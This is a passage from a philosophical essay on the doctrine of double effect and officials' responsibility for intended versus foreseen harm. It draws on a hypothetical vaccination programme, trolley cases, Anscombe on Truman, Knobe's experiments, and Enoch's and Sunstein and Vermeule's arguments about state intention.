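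Goodin (1998), in *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, added an argument from the duties of public roles and extended it to citizens and voters. On this view, a voter choosing between two candidates for health minister should ask which would do more good overall, not which would do more for her own family.

Goodin presents his deontological opponents as people who judge actions by the motives and intentions behind them. Against such people he has a strong case, since the water from a new treatment plant is no less clean because the mayor only wanted votes. But someone can object to the exile's execution without taking any interest in the minister's motives. She can also accept everything Goodin says about impartiality, and point out that an impartial official would count the exile as one of the people she is supposed to protect. So Goodin gives good reasons for officials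 to consider everyone and to care about totals, but it does not follow that they may do whatever improves the total. (David Enoch argues on different grounds that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters less when the agent is a state.)

### Expected and actual results

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1914) asked whether the ethics of an act depends on its actual or its probable consequences. Sidgwick had already said that when people judge an act wrong in the strict sense, they are judging the effects the agent foresaw rather than those that followed.

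A decision can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Suppose the minister orders the programme with its 10% risk of a manufacturing fault, and the fault occurs. A thousand people die, 600 more than if she had done nothing. Her decision was still right by the standard of expected results, because she chose the policy with 145 expected deaths over the one with 400. Now suppose a minister in another country faces the same disease and has the same options, but orders an untested vaccine because its manufacturer is a friend. The evidence suggests that either 20 or 1,000 people will die in total, with equal probability. The expected number of deaths is 510, so he would have done better to do nothing, and much better to order the tested vaccine. By luck, only 20 people die.

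Expected results are a better standard than actual results for judging policymakers, because a minister has to decide before she knows the actual results. Judging by actual results would mean that the careful minister acted wrongly and the gambler acted rightly, a view that people sometimes take with hindsight and that isn't absurd. Expected results are hard to estimate for effects in the distant future. The probabilities must also be those the evidence supports, or the gambler could defend himself by saying that he had felt optimistic.

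### Blame as an act with its own results

Whether the careful minister deserves blame for the thousand deaths is a separate question. For a consequentialist, blaming someone is an act like any other, and people should do it when it has good results. Oakley and Cocking quote Sidgwick on this point in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994). When Sidgwick calls a man responsible for a harmful act, he means that it is right to punish the man, mainly so that fear of punishment will deter him and others from similar acts.

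On this account, the public should probably not blame the careful minister. If blame ruins her career, later ministers will learn that it is safer for them to do nothing about a disease, since voters notice vaccine deaths more than deaths from inaction. The public should blame the gambler, despite his excellent results, because the next minister who copies him may kill a thousand people.

Consequentialists may also have reason to blame someone who did nothing wrong, or to forgive someone who did. The minister who hates the minority ordered the right programme, but the public has good reason to denounce her and remove her from office, because her hatred and the public good will not always lead to the same policy. By contrast, a minister who wrongly delayed a programme, but reported her own mistake within a day, might deserve gentle treatment, so that others will report theirs. (Some utilitarians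 defend an official's feelings of guilt in a similar way, as useful habits, when they reply to Michael Walzer.)

The trouble with this account is that blame can be useful when nobody deserves it. Suppose people start refusing all vaccines after the faulty batch, and the government could restore their confidence by falsely accusing the careful minister of negligence. Accusing her might have better results than telling the truth. Consequentialists can reply that such lies tend to come out and do more damage later, and they are often right. But even if the lie worked perfectly, she would not be culpable, because she was merely unlucky. Consequentialists therefore need an account of when an official deserves blame, in addition to their explanation of when blame is useful.

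### Does equal responsibility refute double effect?

Many consequentialists reject double effect because they think people are equally responsible for the harm they intend and the harm they foresee. The bioethicist Helga Kuhse, whom Oakley and Cocking quote, says that what matters is that a person freely chose a state of affairs that included the foreseen consequence over one that did not, whether she brought it about as a means or as a side effect. Since her responsibility and the consequences are the same in both cases, consequentialists conclude that there is no moral difference between the two acts.

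Oakley and Cocking reply that the conclusion does not follow. Even if people are equally responsible for the harm they intend and the harm they foresee, it may be worse to cause one than the other.

Suppose one surgeon removes a kidney from a willing donor, and another removes one from a patient who has refused. Both surgeons are fully responsible for the loss of the kidney, but only the second has done something wrong, because consent affects what a surgeon may do without affecting how responsible he is for doing it. Intention might likewise affect what policymakers may do without affecting how responsible they are for the consequences. A consequentialist can deny this, or can say that consent matters only because of its results, but either claim needs an argument beyond the fact that the surgeons are equally responsible.

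So Oakley and Cocking's argument succeeds, but it establishes less than a defender of double effect would want. It gives no positive reason to believe the doctrine, which they consider an inadequate attempt to express why intentions matter. It also doesn't weaken the argument from the two premises at the start, which is not about responsibility. It does mean that a consequentialist who wants to refute double effect has to defend premise 1 directly, and cannot rely on the more popular idea that people must answer for what they knowingly do.

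Their point also offers an answer to Anscombe's difficulty. She thought that if a minister were as responsible for the deaths she foresaw as for those she intended, the minister could only weigh one set of deaths against the other. But the minister could refuse to have the exile executed, accept full responsibility for the 350 additional deaths, and still maintain that refusing was permissible and killing him would not have been. To be consistent, she needs to define murder by what the killer does or intends, not by how much responsibility he bears. She can then accept most of what Sidgwick said about responsibility and keep the absolute prohibition on murder.

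Oakley and Cocking make a second, more ambitious claim against consequentialists who say that intentions matter for judging people but not for judging acts. They think this position is inconsistent and leaves no connection between our judgement of an act and our judgement of the person who did it. This seems too strong, because a consequentialist can condemn the minister who hates the minority on the grounds that people with her motives usually do harm, even though on this occasion she ordered the programme that saved the most lives. Her character is then judged by everything she is likely to do, so it is still connected to her acts, but a bad motive need not make every act that comes from it wrong.

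## The deontological view and double effect

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. They reject the consequentialist's first premise, so they can tell a minister not to have an innocent exile executed, however many lives the execution would save. But they must then explain why the same minister may order a vaccination programme that she knows will kill ten people, and many appeal to double effect to do so.

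The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it in the thirteenth century to justify killing in self-defence. Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. He held that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

### The four conditions

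The Catholic theologian Joseph Mangan gave a standard version of the doctrine in 1949. A person may do something that has both a good effect and a bad one if:

1. the act itself is good, or at least morally neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

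The vaccination programme meets all four conditions. Vaccinating people is a good thing to do. By Duff's test, the minister does not intend the ten deaths. They are also not her means of protecting others, because they do nothing to protect anybody else. Preventing 360 deaths from the disease is a serious enough reason to allow ten from the vaccine, whereas preventing a few thousand mild rashes would not be.

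Suppose instead that chemists can make the vaccine only from the livers of ten healthy people who have a rare immunity. This vaccine causes no fatal reactions, but the ten die when surgeons take their livers by force. Forty others still die of the disease, so the total is again 50. The minister's reason is as serious as before, but this programme seems to fail the other three conditions. Cutting out a healthy person's liver without consent is neither good nor neutral. The minister has the ten killed on purpose, and killing them is her means of getting the vaccine. Defenders of double effect conclude that she may order the original programme but not this one, whereas a consequentialist who counts only deaths will rank the two equally.

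Roughley argues in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that the list of conditions is longer than necessary. Almost any bodily movement is neutral in itself, so he takes "the act itself" to mean what the agent intends to do, which brings condition 1 close to condition 2. Condition 3 is absurd if it is only about causes. To adapt his example, suppose news of the ten vaccine deaths frightens people into staying at home, and this stops the epidemic. The deaths would then be the means by which the programme saved lives, so on the causal reading the minister would have acted wrongly because of something she neither planned nor expected. She would have acted permissibly if the programme had achieved nothing. Condition 3 makes more sense as a ban on *intending* the bad effect as a means. The doctrine then requires only that the agent not intend the harm and have a proportionate reason for causing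 it.

### Bombers, trolleys and President Truman

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two wartime pilots. A strategic bomber destroys a weapons depot, knowing that the explosion will kill nearby civilians. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. The raids shorten the war equally. If the civilians survived, the strategic bomber would still have achieved his aim, but the terror bomber would not.

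Another famous pair involves a trolley and a surgeon. In Trolley, which Judith Jarvis Thomson adapted from a case of Philippa Foot's, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Transplant, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not kill the visitor. Double effect explains why, since the bystander has no use for the man on the side track, while the surgeon needs the visitor's body. (Foot herself came to prefer a different explanation, that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them.)

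Anscombe applied the doctrine to Harry Truman's order to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Because of that order, she opposed Oxford University's 1956 proposal to give him an honorary degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956), she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "the innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying the means of fighting, such as a farmer whose wheat may feed soldiers. An air force that attacks munitions factories as carefully as it can is still statistically certain to kill innocent people, but she did not count that as murder.

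Truman's defenders said the bombs had saved lives. Anscombe agreed that, given the conditions, they probably had, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But she pointed out that the Allies had helped to create those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender and disregarding Japan's wish to negotiate. (Historians still argue about how serious that wish was.) This is a good argument even for people who reject double effect. An official who says she had only two terrible options may have to answer for closing off the others. If the health minister had cancelled an order for a safer vaccine the year before, to save money, she could not defend herself just by comparing 50 deaths with 400.

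### What officials owe for side effects

Double effect does not excuse every unintended harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain. Anscombe thought that causing a death as a side effect could be murder if the person responsible was unscrupulous about the risks. She printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent who said that the British had bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of people. The bombing was meant to trap some retreating Germans, and Anscombe thought her correspondent had a point.

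In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must do more than keep them proportionate. They must also try to reduce them, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. He admired Free French airmen who flew low over occupied France, at greater risk to themselves, to hit their targets more precisely. He set the limit roughly where any further risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

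Suppose the minister could save four of the ten by stationing emergency teams at every clinic. Her programme is proportionate without the teams, but on Walzer's principle she should pay for them unless they are so expensive that the programme would collapse. The principle is harder to apply to a minister because she spends other people's money, whereas the airmen risked their own lives. If she takes the money from the cancer wards, she has to consider the harm to cancer patients too. Some precautions are cheap, though. The laws of war require commanders to give civilians advance warning of an attack where they can, and a minister can at least tell people about the fatal reaction before they have the injection.

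So officials remain answerable for foreseen harm under double effect. Anscombe's published work leaves this in doubt, because she wrote that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions. But in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, Stuchlik (2024) reports that her unpublished papers distinguish causing something, being accountable for it and being guilty of it, which correspond closely to causal responsibility, answerability and culpability. On her view, people are accountable for side effects they expect and for those they could and should have found out about. The minister is therefore accountable for the ten vaccine deaths but probably not guilty of them. If the minister takes the livers, Anscombe would reject an appeal to the 360 people saved as an attempt to justify murder rather than to show that it was not murder.

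### Kant's rule about bad results

Immanuel Kant judged responsibility for results without regard to what a person intends or foresees. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that a person is responsible for the bad results of doing wrong and gets credit for the good results of doing more than she owes. If she does exactly what she owes, she is not responsible for the results, good or bad.

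He applied the rule to lying in "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy", from the same year. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. You lie and say he has gone out. Unknown to you, your friend really has slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held that you must answer for the death, even though you meant well and could not have foreseen it. He also held that you would not have to answer for it if you had told the truth and the murderer had found your friend indoors.

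An official's promise is a good test of Kant's rule. Suppose a minister has promised to send 100,000 doses to a neighbouring country by the first of March. In February the disease spreads unexpectedly fast at home, and she learns that if she keeps her promise, 30 more of her own citizens will die. The neighbour has no cases yet and would lose little by waiting a month. Under Kant's rule, she is not responsible for any of the 30 deaths if she sends the doses on time, but if she keeps them back and a freak fire at the warehouse kills two guards, she is responsible for the guards' deaths.

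Both results are hard to believe as claims about answerability. The families of the 30 are surely entitled to ask why she sent the doses, since she knew what would happen, and it would be strange to hold her to account for a fire that nobody could have expected. The part that protects people who do their duty is more plausible as a rule about blame. Other countries rely on a government's promises, and a minister who keeps one despite terrible consequences may have done nothing wrong.

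But that depends on whether keeping the promise was her duty. Kant thought that genuine duties never conflict, so he would have to say whether she was obliged to send the doses or to protect her own citizens. His rule can't settle this, because it assigns responsibility for the results only once we know which act was wrong. Officials who plead good intentions can't rely on the rule either, because it holds the liar at the door responsible even though he meant well.

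### What exactly does the minister intend?

The minister who orders the removal of the livers could protest that she intended only to obtain ten livers, not to kill anyone. If the ten people had somehow survived without them, she would have been delighted, and the country would still have had its vaccine. Roughley recalls that Pascal criticized the Jesuits for similar reasoning, complaining that it let people make almost any act permissible by redirecting their intentions. Philosophers now call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them seems like cheating.

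The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *look* dead for long enough to demoralise the enemy, and does not need anyone to die. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber still has to produce that appearance somehow, and has chosen to do so by killing people.

This is a good reply to Bennett, but it does not work for a case of Mark Johnston's. Enemy leaders in an impregnable fortress have screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and will surrender if they see that this has happened. The other side bombs a small town. The leaders surrender because they see the explosion on their screens, and the deaths contribute nothing to their decision. Delaney falls back on Foot's suggestion that some effects are too close to the means for anyone to intend one without the other.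 He admits that nobody has made "closeness" precise, which is why he supports the idea only with reservations. He also warns against "backsolving", which is deciding first that an act is wrong and then, to match that verdict, classifying the harm as intended.

Warren Quinn offered a better defence in 1989. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and harms them as a result, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. Quinn called this direct agency. The terror bomber and the minister who takes the livers both use their victims this way, whatever they hope will happen to the victims afterwards. The strategic bomber does not, since the people who live near the depot are no use to him. Quinn thought direct agency was sometimes permissible but needed a greater benefit to justify it.

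His definition is broader than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it includes risky surgery, because the surgeon deliberately involves the patient in a dangerous operation. It also seems to include the original vaccination programme, because the minister has people injected to make them immune, and ten die of the injection.

Quinn's defenders can reply that vaccination is in each person's own interest, since it cuts the risk of death from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 20,000, and that people who turn up at a clinic have agreed to it. That seems right about the minister's programme, but it would not justify every programme. Suppose the disease kills only old people, and the government vaccinates children to stop them spreading it. Any child who dies of the reaction has died for somebody else's benefit. Quinn's view implies, and many parents would agree, that this programme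 needs more justification than one with the same death toll in which everyone takes the risk for their own protection.

### The Loop

Thomson raised a different problem in 1985 by adding a piece of track. In the Loop case, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander can now save the five only if the trolley hits the man, which makes him as much a means as the surgeon's visitor. Yet Thomson found it hard to believe that a few extra yards of track, which the trolley will never reach, could make turning the trolley wrong.

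Surveys suggest that many people agree with her. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) reports that in an earlier study by Marc Hauser and others, 89% of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but only 11% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. Its own replication, with 6,842 participants, found 71% and 17%. Hauser's study also included two versions of the Loop. In one, a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man is standing in front of the object. If double effect explained the judgements about pushing, the gap between these versions should be similar to the gap of 78 percentage points between turning and pushing. It was 16 points, with 56% accepting turning the trolley into the man and 72% accepting turning it towards the object.

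So using someone as a means seems to affect people's judgements, but most of their horror at pushing must come from something else, perhaps the use of bodily force. A majority can be wrong, and a defender of double effect can insist that the bystander in the Loop must not turn the trolley. (Thomson eventually decided that bystanders should not turn it even in the ordinary case.) Someone who follows Quinn could say instead that using the man needs more justification, and that saving five lives is enough. But then he needs another principle to explain why saving five lives is not enough to justify what the surgeon does, because double effect cannot explain it.

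### Is intention about the act or the agent?

Thomson also argued that intentions have nothing to do with whether an act is permissible. She imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and asks whether he may. In her view, it would be bizarre to tell him that it depends on his intentions. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, which he can't learn about by examining his own mind.

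T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished what a person may do from how well that person decided. On his account, the terror bomber's plan is wrong because frightening others is not the sort of gain that can justify killing civilians, whereas destroying a depot can be. The bomber's intention shows that he mistook a bad reason for a good one, but it does not make the act wrong.

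The case of the minister who orders the vaccination programme because she hates a minority supports Thomson and Scanlon. She hopes for the deaths, so if condition 2 covers private hopes, she may not order a programme that her well-meaning colleague may order, even though cancelling it would lead to 350 more deaths. A defender of double effect could reply that she should order it for a better reason, but Sidgwick's doubt about whether people can choose their motives applies here too.

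The best defence of double effect is that an intention can be part of a plan and not just a feeling. Suppose the civilians leave town the night before the raid. The strategic bomber will be relieved and will bomb the depot anyway, while the terror bomber will have to look for them. Anyone approving one of these plans therefore needs to know its aim, even if both have the same expected death toll. This argument is more convincing than an appeal to what the pilot feels, and it gives a sensible answer about the two ministers. If they issue the same instructions and would revise them in the same way, they have the same plan, and the hatred is a fact only about the minister who feels it. Thomson could still say that the aim makes no difference in a single raid where nothing changes, and she may well be right.

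Anscombe made a similar point about a pair of cases in which she expected philosophers to scoff at the distinction. A man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and water is rising behind him. The people inside can escape by blowing him up with dynamite or by moving a rock, which would open another exit but roll down and crush his head. According to Stuchlik, Anscombe thought that people who would move the rock but refuse to use the dynamite show that they reject any policy of using innocent deaths as a means. She was not certain that even moving the rock was permissible. Rejecting that policy is a good reason to trust such people with power, but it is a fact about the people, as Thomson and Scanlon would more or less say.

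### What people call intentional

Officials who say they did not intend some harm may not persuade the public. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Half the people got the same story except that the programme would *help* the environment, which the chairman cared about just as little.

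Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment, about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill without caring whether they live or die, had similar results. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 for praise. This resembles the asymmetry Duff described between the river the factory owner pollutes and the jobs he creates.

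Other researchers have repeated the chairman experiment many times. FORRT's database of replications, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successful replications from 2018. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference, 90.5% against 7.5%. It was larger still among managers, and smaller among first-generation immigrants. At least one replication failed. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the pattern among 416 Iranian students, but he used 16 scenarios, with only 26 students for each.

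These results raise a problem for double effect. If people call a harm intentional *because* they disapprove of it, their judgements about the two bombers may also start from disapproval, which would make them poor evidence for the doctrine. But Knobe asked a yes-or-no question about whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", so people could not answer that he did it knowingly but without aiming to. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports that when people can choose among several descriptions, they distinguish "knowingly" from "intentionally" and rarely call a bad side effect intentional. So ordinary people may understand the distinction, and use "intentionally" when it is the only way to say that the chairman is at fault.

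People also blame others for harm that they do not consider intentional. In the German study, the 110 people who said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. An official therefore gains only a little by convincing people that the harm was a side effect. But the chairman had said that he did not care, and some of the blame may be for that. A minister who had paid for emergency teams at every clinic could expect less blame.

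## Whether intentions matter when the agent is a state

The minister who orders the vaccination programme has her own intentions, but many policies have no single author. Suppose a parliament adopts the programme by 200 votes to 100. Of the 200 in favour, 120 want to save lives, 50 want to please the manufacturer, and 30 hope the fatal reaction will kill members of a minority they hate. Does the state intend the ten deaths?

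The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) that whether a state intends a harm or only foresees it has no moral importance of its own. He is suspicious of this distinction even for individuals, but thinks the case against it is much stronger for states.

### Enoch's argument

The argument is about whether a state's intentions matter intrinsically, meaning that they make a moral difference by themselves and not just as a sign of something else. A government that aims to kill people will probably kill more of them later than one that regrets their deaths, so its aims are worth knowing whether or not they matter intrinsically.

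The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state's intention, if it has one, is the product of votes, procedures and divided labour.
2. Something put together in this way is a poor candidate for intrinsic moral weight, even if a person's intention has such weight.
3. Officials have to consider a policy's effects on everyone, so they cannot treat a harm they foresee as less their concern because they did not aim at it.
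4. Therefore, the difference between intending and foreseeing harm has no intrinsic moral significance for what states do.

Premise 1 leaves open whether states have intentions. Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour. Enoch sees no difficulty in principle in attributing intentions to a state if functionalists are right, since a state has ways of making decisions and can be fairly consistent over time. But if only a being with experiences can have intentions, France has none, because it presumably has no experiences.

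Premise 2 is plausible for the parliament. Kant, whom Enoch cites, thought that a good will is good in itself, whatever it achieves. That is believable about a kind nurse, but much less so about 200 votes cast for three different reasons. Suppose that after the next election most of the programme's supporters hate the minority, while the law and the death toll stay the same. It would be odd if that made the programme impermissible.

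Enoch adds that people often decide first that a state is responsible for some harm, and only then say that it intended it. Anyone who reasons in that order can't use the intention to prove the responsibility. (He thinks people may do this to some extent with individuals too, which fits Knobe's results about the company chairman.)

However, premise 2 is less convincing when a policy's aim is part of its design. Suppose parliament adopts the programme that makes the vaccine from ten people's livers. The members may again have voted for three different reasons, but the law orders officials to find ten people with the rare immunity and to search for any who escape. The state therefore has a clear plan to use these people, written in the statute, even if its motives are mixed.

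Premise 3 depends on a difference between private life and public office. A woman who opens a good bakery may ruin the old one across the road, and she hardly has to justify this to anyone. But the official who decides how many bakeries to license has to consider both bakers and their customers, because looking after all of them is her job. If she says that she foresaw the old baker's ruin but didn't aim at it, she seems to be evading the question. (Goodin makes similar points about public office.)

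This is true of ministers and legislators, but less so of officials with narrower jobs. A tax inspector may know that collecting the tax a struggling firm owes will close it. If she waived the tax out of concern for the workers, she would be making a decision that belongs to parliament. The division of labour in premise 1 therefore limits premise 3, since one reason to divide labour is that not everybody has to consider everything.

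Another problem is that premise 3 is about responsibility, while the conclusion is about permissibility. As Oakley and Cocking pointed out, being equally responsible for two harms does not mean that it was equally permissible to cause them. So premise 3 is a good reason to hold officials answerable for side effects, but does little to show that a state may do on purpose whatever it may do as a side effect.

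### The appropriate-question test

Enoch also proposes a test for whether a fact matters morally: imagine someone asking about it while deciding what to do. The bystander at the trolley switch can sensibly ask how many people are on each track, but it would be strange for him to ask whether the side track loops back to the main one. If someone knows how many people will die in each case, Enoch finds something inappropriate in his then asking how many of them *he* will have killed. He thinks such questions sound even worse when officials ask them.

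His example for states is a committee that decides how to use a drug that other people will administer. Suppose it has to choose between two ways of allocating a limited supply, and already knows how many patients will live and die under each. One member says she can't vote until she knows whether the patients who die under the first plan will die as a means of saving the others or as a side effect. Her colleagues would probably think this distinction was irrelevant to their decision.

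The member is asking how the deaths would come about, whereas Thomson's pilot examines his own mind to find out whether he may drop a bomb. Enoch separates a version of the distinction about the agent's mental states from one about the causal structure of events. He uses the test against the causal version and doubts whether it even makes sense for the mental one. If the member asked what she would be intending when she voted, the answer might change her intention. The argument about votes and procedures counts only against the mental version, because a state without clear intentions can still kill people as a means.

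The test is good for showing that some distinctions are too technical to matter, but its results depend on how the member words her question. Suppose the committee is choosing between the two vaccination programmes, each of which leaves 50 people dead. A member would sound pedantic if she asked whether the ten deaths are "means or side effects", but obviously sensible if she asked whether surgeons will cut out ten people's livers by force. Yet both questions are partly about whether the programme uses the ten people to save the others.

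Enoch considers a reply of this kind. He agrees that "will I be violating anyone's rights?" is an appropriate question, but says that someone must explain why the surgeon's visitor has a right against being killed that the man on the side track lacks. He expects that explanation to raise the old difficulties again. He may be right, but a committee can know that people have a right to keep their livers even if philosophers haven't yet explained why. Someone who follows Enoch can also condemn the liver programme without mentioning intentions, perhaps because the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

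### How far the argument goes

Enoch recommends being suspicious of the distinction between intending and foreseeing rather than rejecting it outright. He admits that he has not discussed every version of it or every argument for it. He also accepts that his point about state intentions is weaker where one leader decides. Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs was largely his own, as is the health minister's decision in the original example. In such cases, the argument gets little support from premises 1 and 2 and depends on the official's duty to consider everyone.

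The argument does not affect the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen harm, because an official can consider everyone and still not know about a drug that chemists will invent in fifteen years.

Suppose one state destroys a weapons depot, expecting to kill 500 civilians, and another kills 500 civilians to spread terror. If the conclusion is right, the first state can't claim to be better just because it didn't aim at the deaths. Both states would then have to be held to the same standard, but the conclusion doesn't determine what that standard should be. One person might infer that terror bombing is sometimes permissible, and another that states should be permitted to kill far fewer civilians as a side effect than they now do.

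One objection is that a state is just its citizens acting together through a government, so if it matters whether each citizen intends a harm, it is hard to see why it would stop mattering when the state acts. The natural reply is that people can acquire different duties by taking on a role. A mother may favour her own child when she buys presents, but not when she marks exams as a teacher.

That reply shows that the morality of private life need not apply unchanged to government, but it does not show that intentions stop mattering there. Doctors have duties that other people lack, but those duties do not permit them to take kidneys from unwilling patients. The objection is also right that each of the 30 members who voted out of hatred is culpable for his own intention, whether or not the state intends anything.

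Enoch also answers defenders of expressive theories of law, who judge a law partly by the attitudes it expresses. Suppose a government makes members of a minority enter its clinics by a back door but gives them the same care as everyone else. On an expressive theory, the rule is wrong because it expresses contempt. If so, a state's attitudes seem to matter after all, and its intentions might matter in the same way.

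His main example is a 2000 article by Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who say that expressing an attitude through action means acting on the reasons the attitude gives us. Enoch, like the legal theorist Matthew Adler, finds this definition extremely broad. If expressing contempt is just acting on contemptuous reasons, he argues, Anderson and Pildes could drop the word "express" and talk about reasons directly.

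He is right that the theory, so defined, gives no independent support to the view that intentions matter. But this does not show that a state's reasons are unimportant. Perhaps a better account of the back door is that it humiliates people, whatever its designers intended. A government could introduce such a rule only to shorten the queues and still humiliate the people who have to use the back door. On this account, the humiliation is another effect that officials should foresee and answer for, and Enoch can accept that without changing his position.

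### Looking at the rationale instead

A more promising alternative is to look at the reasons for a policy instead of the minds of the people who adopted it. Seana Shiffrin (2003), in *Speech, Death, and Double Effect*, discusses an apparent conflict in American constitutional law. Courts rarely let the state hold speakers liable for crimes their speech inspires. Yet the state may forbid assisted suicide partly because letting some people choose to die may lead to the deaths of others who do not want to. According to Enoch, Shiffrin agrees that state intentions raise a difficulty, but thinks it disappears if double effect is about intentions "more objectively understood", in terms of the rationale for an action. Enoch says he is not entirely clear what she means.

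One way to distinguish the two programmes is by what the case for each depends on. The case for the ordinary vaccination programme is that it prevents 360 deaths from the disease, which would be just as good a case if the ten people survived. The case for the liver programme depends on obtaining the livers. This difference does not depend on how many members of parliament hated anyone. Members can also read the case for each programme before they vote, but they cannot observe each other's motives directly.

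The law professor Sherry Colb reached a similar view in her last years. According to Michael Dorf's *Sherry Colb's Penultimate Article* (2023), she thought double effect should be about the permissible intentions a person *could* have in doing something, not the intention that person actually has. On this view, the 30 hostile members do not make the programme impermissible, because the other 170 show that someone can vote for it with a decent aim.

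Enoch's reply to the philosopher William FitzPatrick also applies to Colb. If some acts can have a permissible intention behind them and others cannot, something must explain the difference, and Enoch thinks only the causal structure can. The intentions then add nothing to the explanation. His argument seems correct, and it means the rationale view is no longer really about intention.

That may be an acceptable drawback. If a member of the drug committee asks, "Does our case for this plan depend on what we do to these people against their will?", her question easily passes the appropriate-question test. So the rationale view keeps much of double effect's appeal, including its conclusion about the livers, without requiring anyone to find out what a parliament was thinking.

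Officials can invent a respectable rationale for a policy. A legislature that wants to stop a minority from voting may require every voter to pass a reading test and say that it wants an informed electorate. Knowing the legislature's real aim helps people see that the stated argument is bad and that officials will probably mark the tests unfairly.

### Acts and omissions of government

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made a parallel argument about the difference between acting and failing to act in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2006). They assumed for the sake of argument that each execution prevents about eighteen murders, a finding that John Donohue, Justin Wolfers and many other experts rejected. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that if the finding were true, a state that refused to execute murderers would be condemning innocent people to death, and capital punishment might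 be obligatory.

People usually resist this by saying that the state carries out an execution but merely allows a murder it fails to deter. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a government with two packages of policies for reducing murder. Package A includes imprisonment, life sentences without parole, and programmes to keep released prisoners from offending again. Package B adds the death penalty. Unlike a bystander, the government has to have some policy on murder, so it chooses package A even if it just leaves the existing laws in place.

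Sunstein and Vermeule also consider why the distinction might be sound for individuals. People who injure others usually show worse character than people who fail to help, and a general duty to help everyone would leave little room for a life of one's own. The second reason fails for officials, who cannot complain that a request to prevent domestic violence interferes with their liberty. They imagine an absolute monarch who sets all the laws on homicide and, when her subjects kill each other, claims a private person's freedom not to intervene, a claim they call farcical.

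This is a convincing argument about answerability, and it supports Weber's view that politicians answer for what they let happen.

Sunstein and Vermeule go further and say that in collective decisions intention becomes "too attenuated to bear the moral weight" that people put on it. They point out that regulators who refuse to adopt a drug-safety rule do not intend any deaths, but nobody would accept this as a defence if the rule would have saved many lives. They suspect that people discount the victims of murders the state failed to deter mainly because nobody can name them in advance.

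The legal scholar Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, agreed that government has special moral duties but thought Sunstein and Vermeule's argument failed for criminal justice. She said they had to reject not only the difference between acts and omissions but also the difference between killing on purpose and knowingly or recklessly letting people die. She complained that they offered "surprisingly little in the way of argument" for the second step.

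Enoch agrees with them about states but thinks she is partly right. He says they sometimes conflate the two distinctions. The two wartime pilots show why this is a mistake, since both act but only one aims at civilian deaths. He also doubts their suggestion that deontologists could accept their conclusion. They had argued that most modern deontologists allow an exception when enough lives are at stake, and that eighteen lives for one is near the point where many would allow it. He thinks they do not realise how radical their view is.

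Steiker is right about the gap, and the claim that a state's intentions are attenuated is especially weak for executions. A death warrant names the person whom the state is going to kill. If he survives, the execution has failed and officials may try again. By contrast, package A would be a greater success if nobody committed another murder. The two packages therefore differ in what the state aims at, however many people voted for each. A government does have to choose some package, but having to choose doesn't make the choice a matter of counting, as the choice between the ordinary vaccine and the livers shows.

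Showing that the state kills on purpose does not show that purposeful killing by a state is always worse, and Sunstein and Vermeule can fairly ask for an argument that it is. Steiker has a better argument, about punishment. She says that executions are a form of punishment, which can be unjust in ways that go beyond the general wrongness of killing, for instance by being out of proportion to the crime. If only the number of deaths mattered, she argues, a state might have to execute innocent members of a murderer's family whenever doing so would deter enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience* likewise objects that the reasoning would justify injustices by states besides executions.

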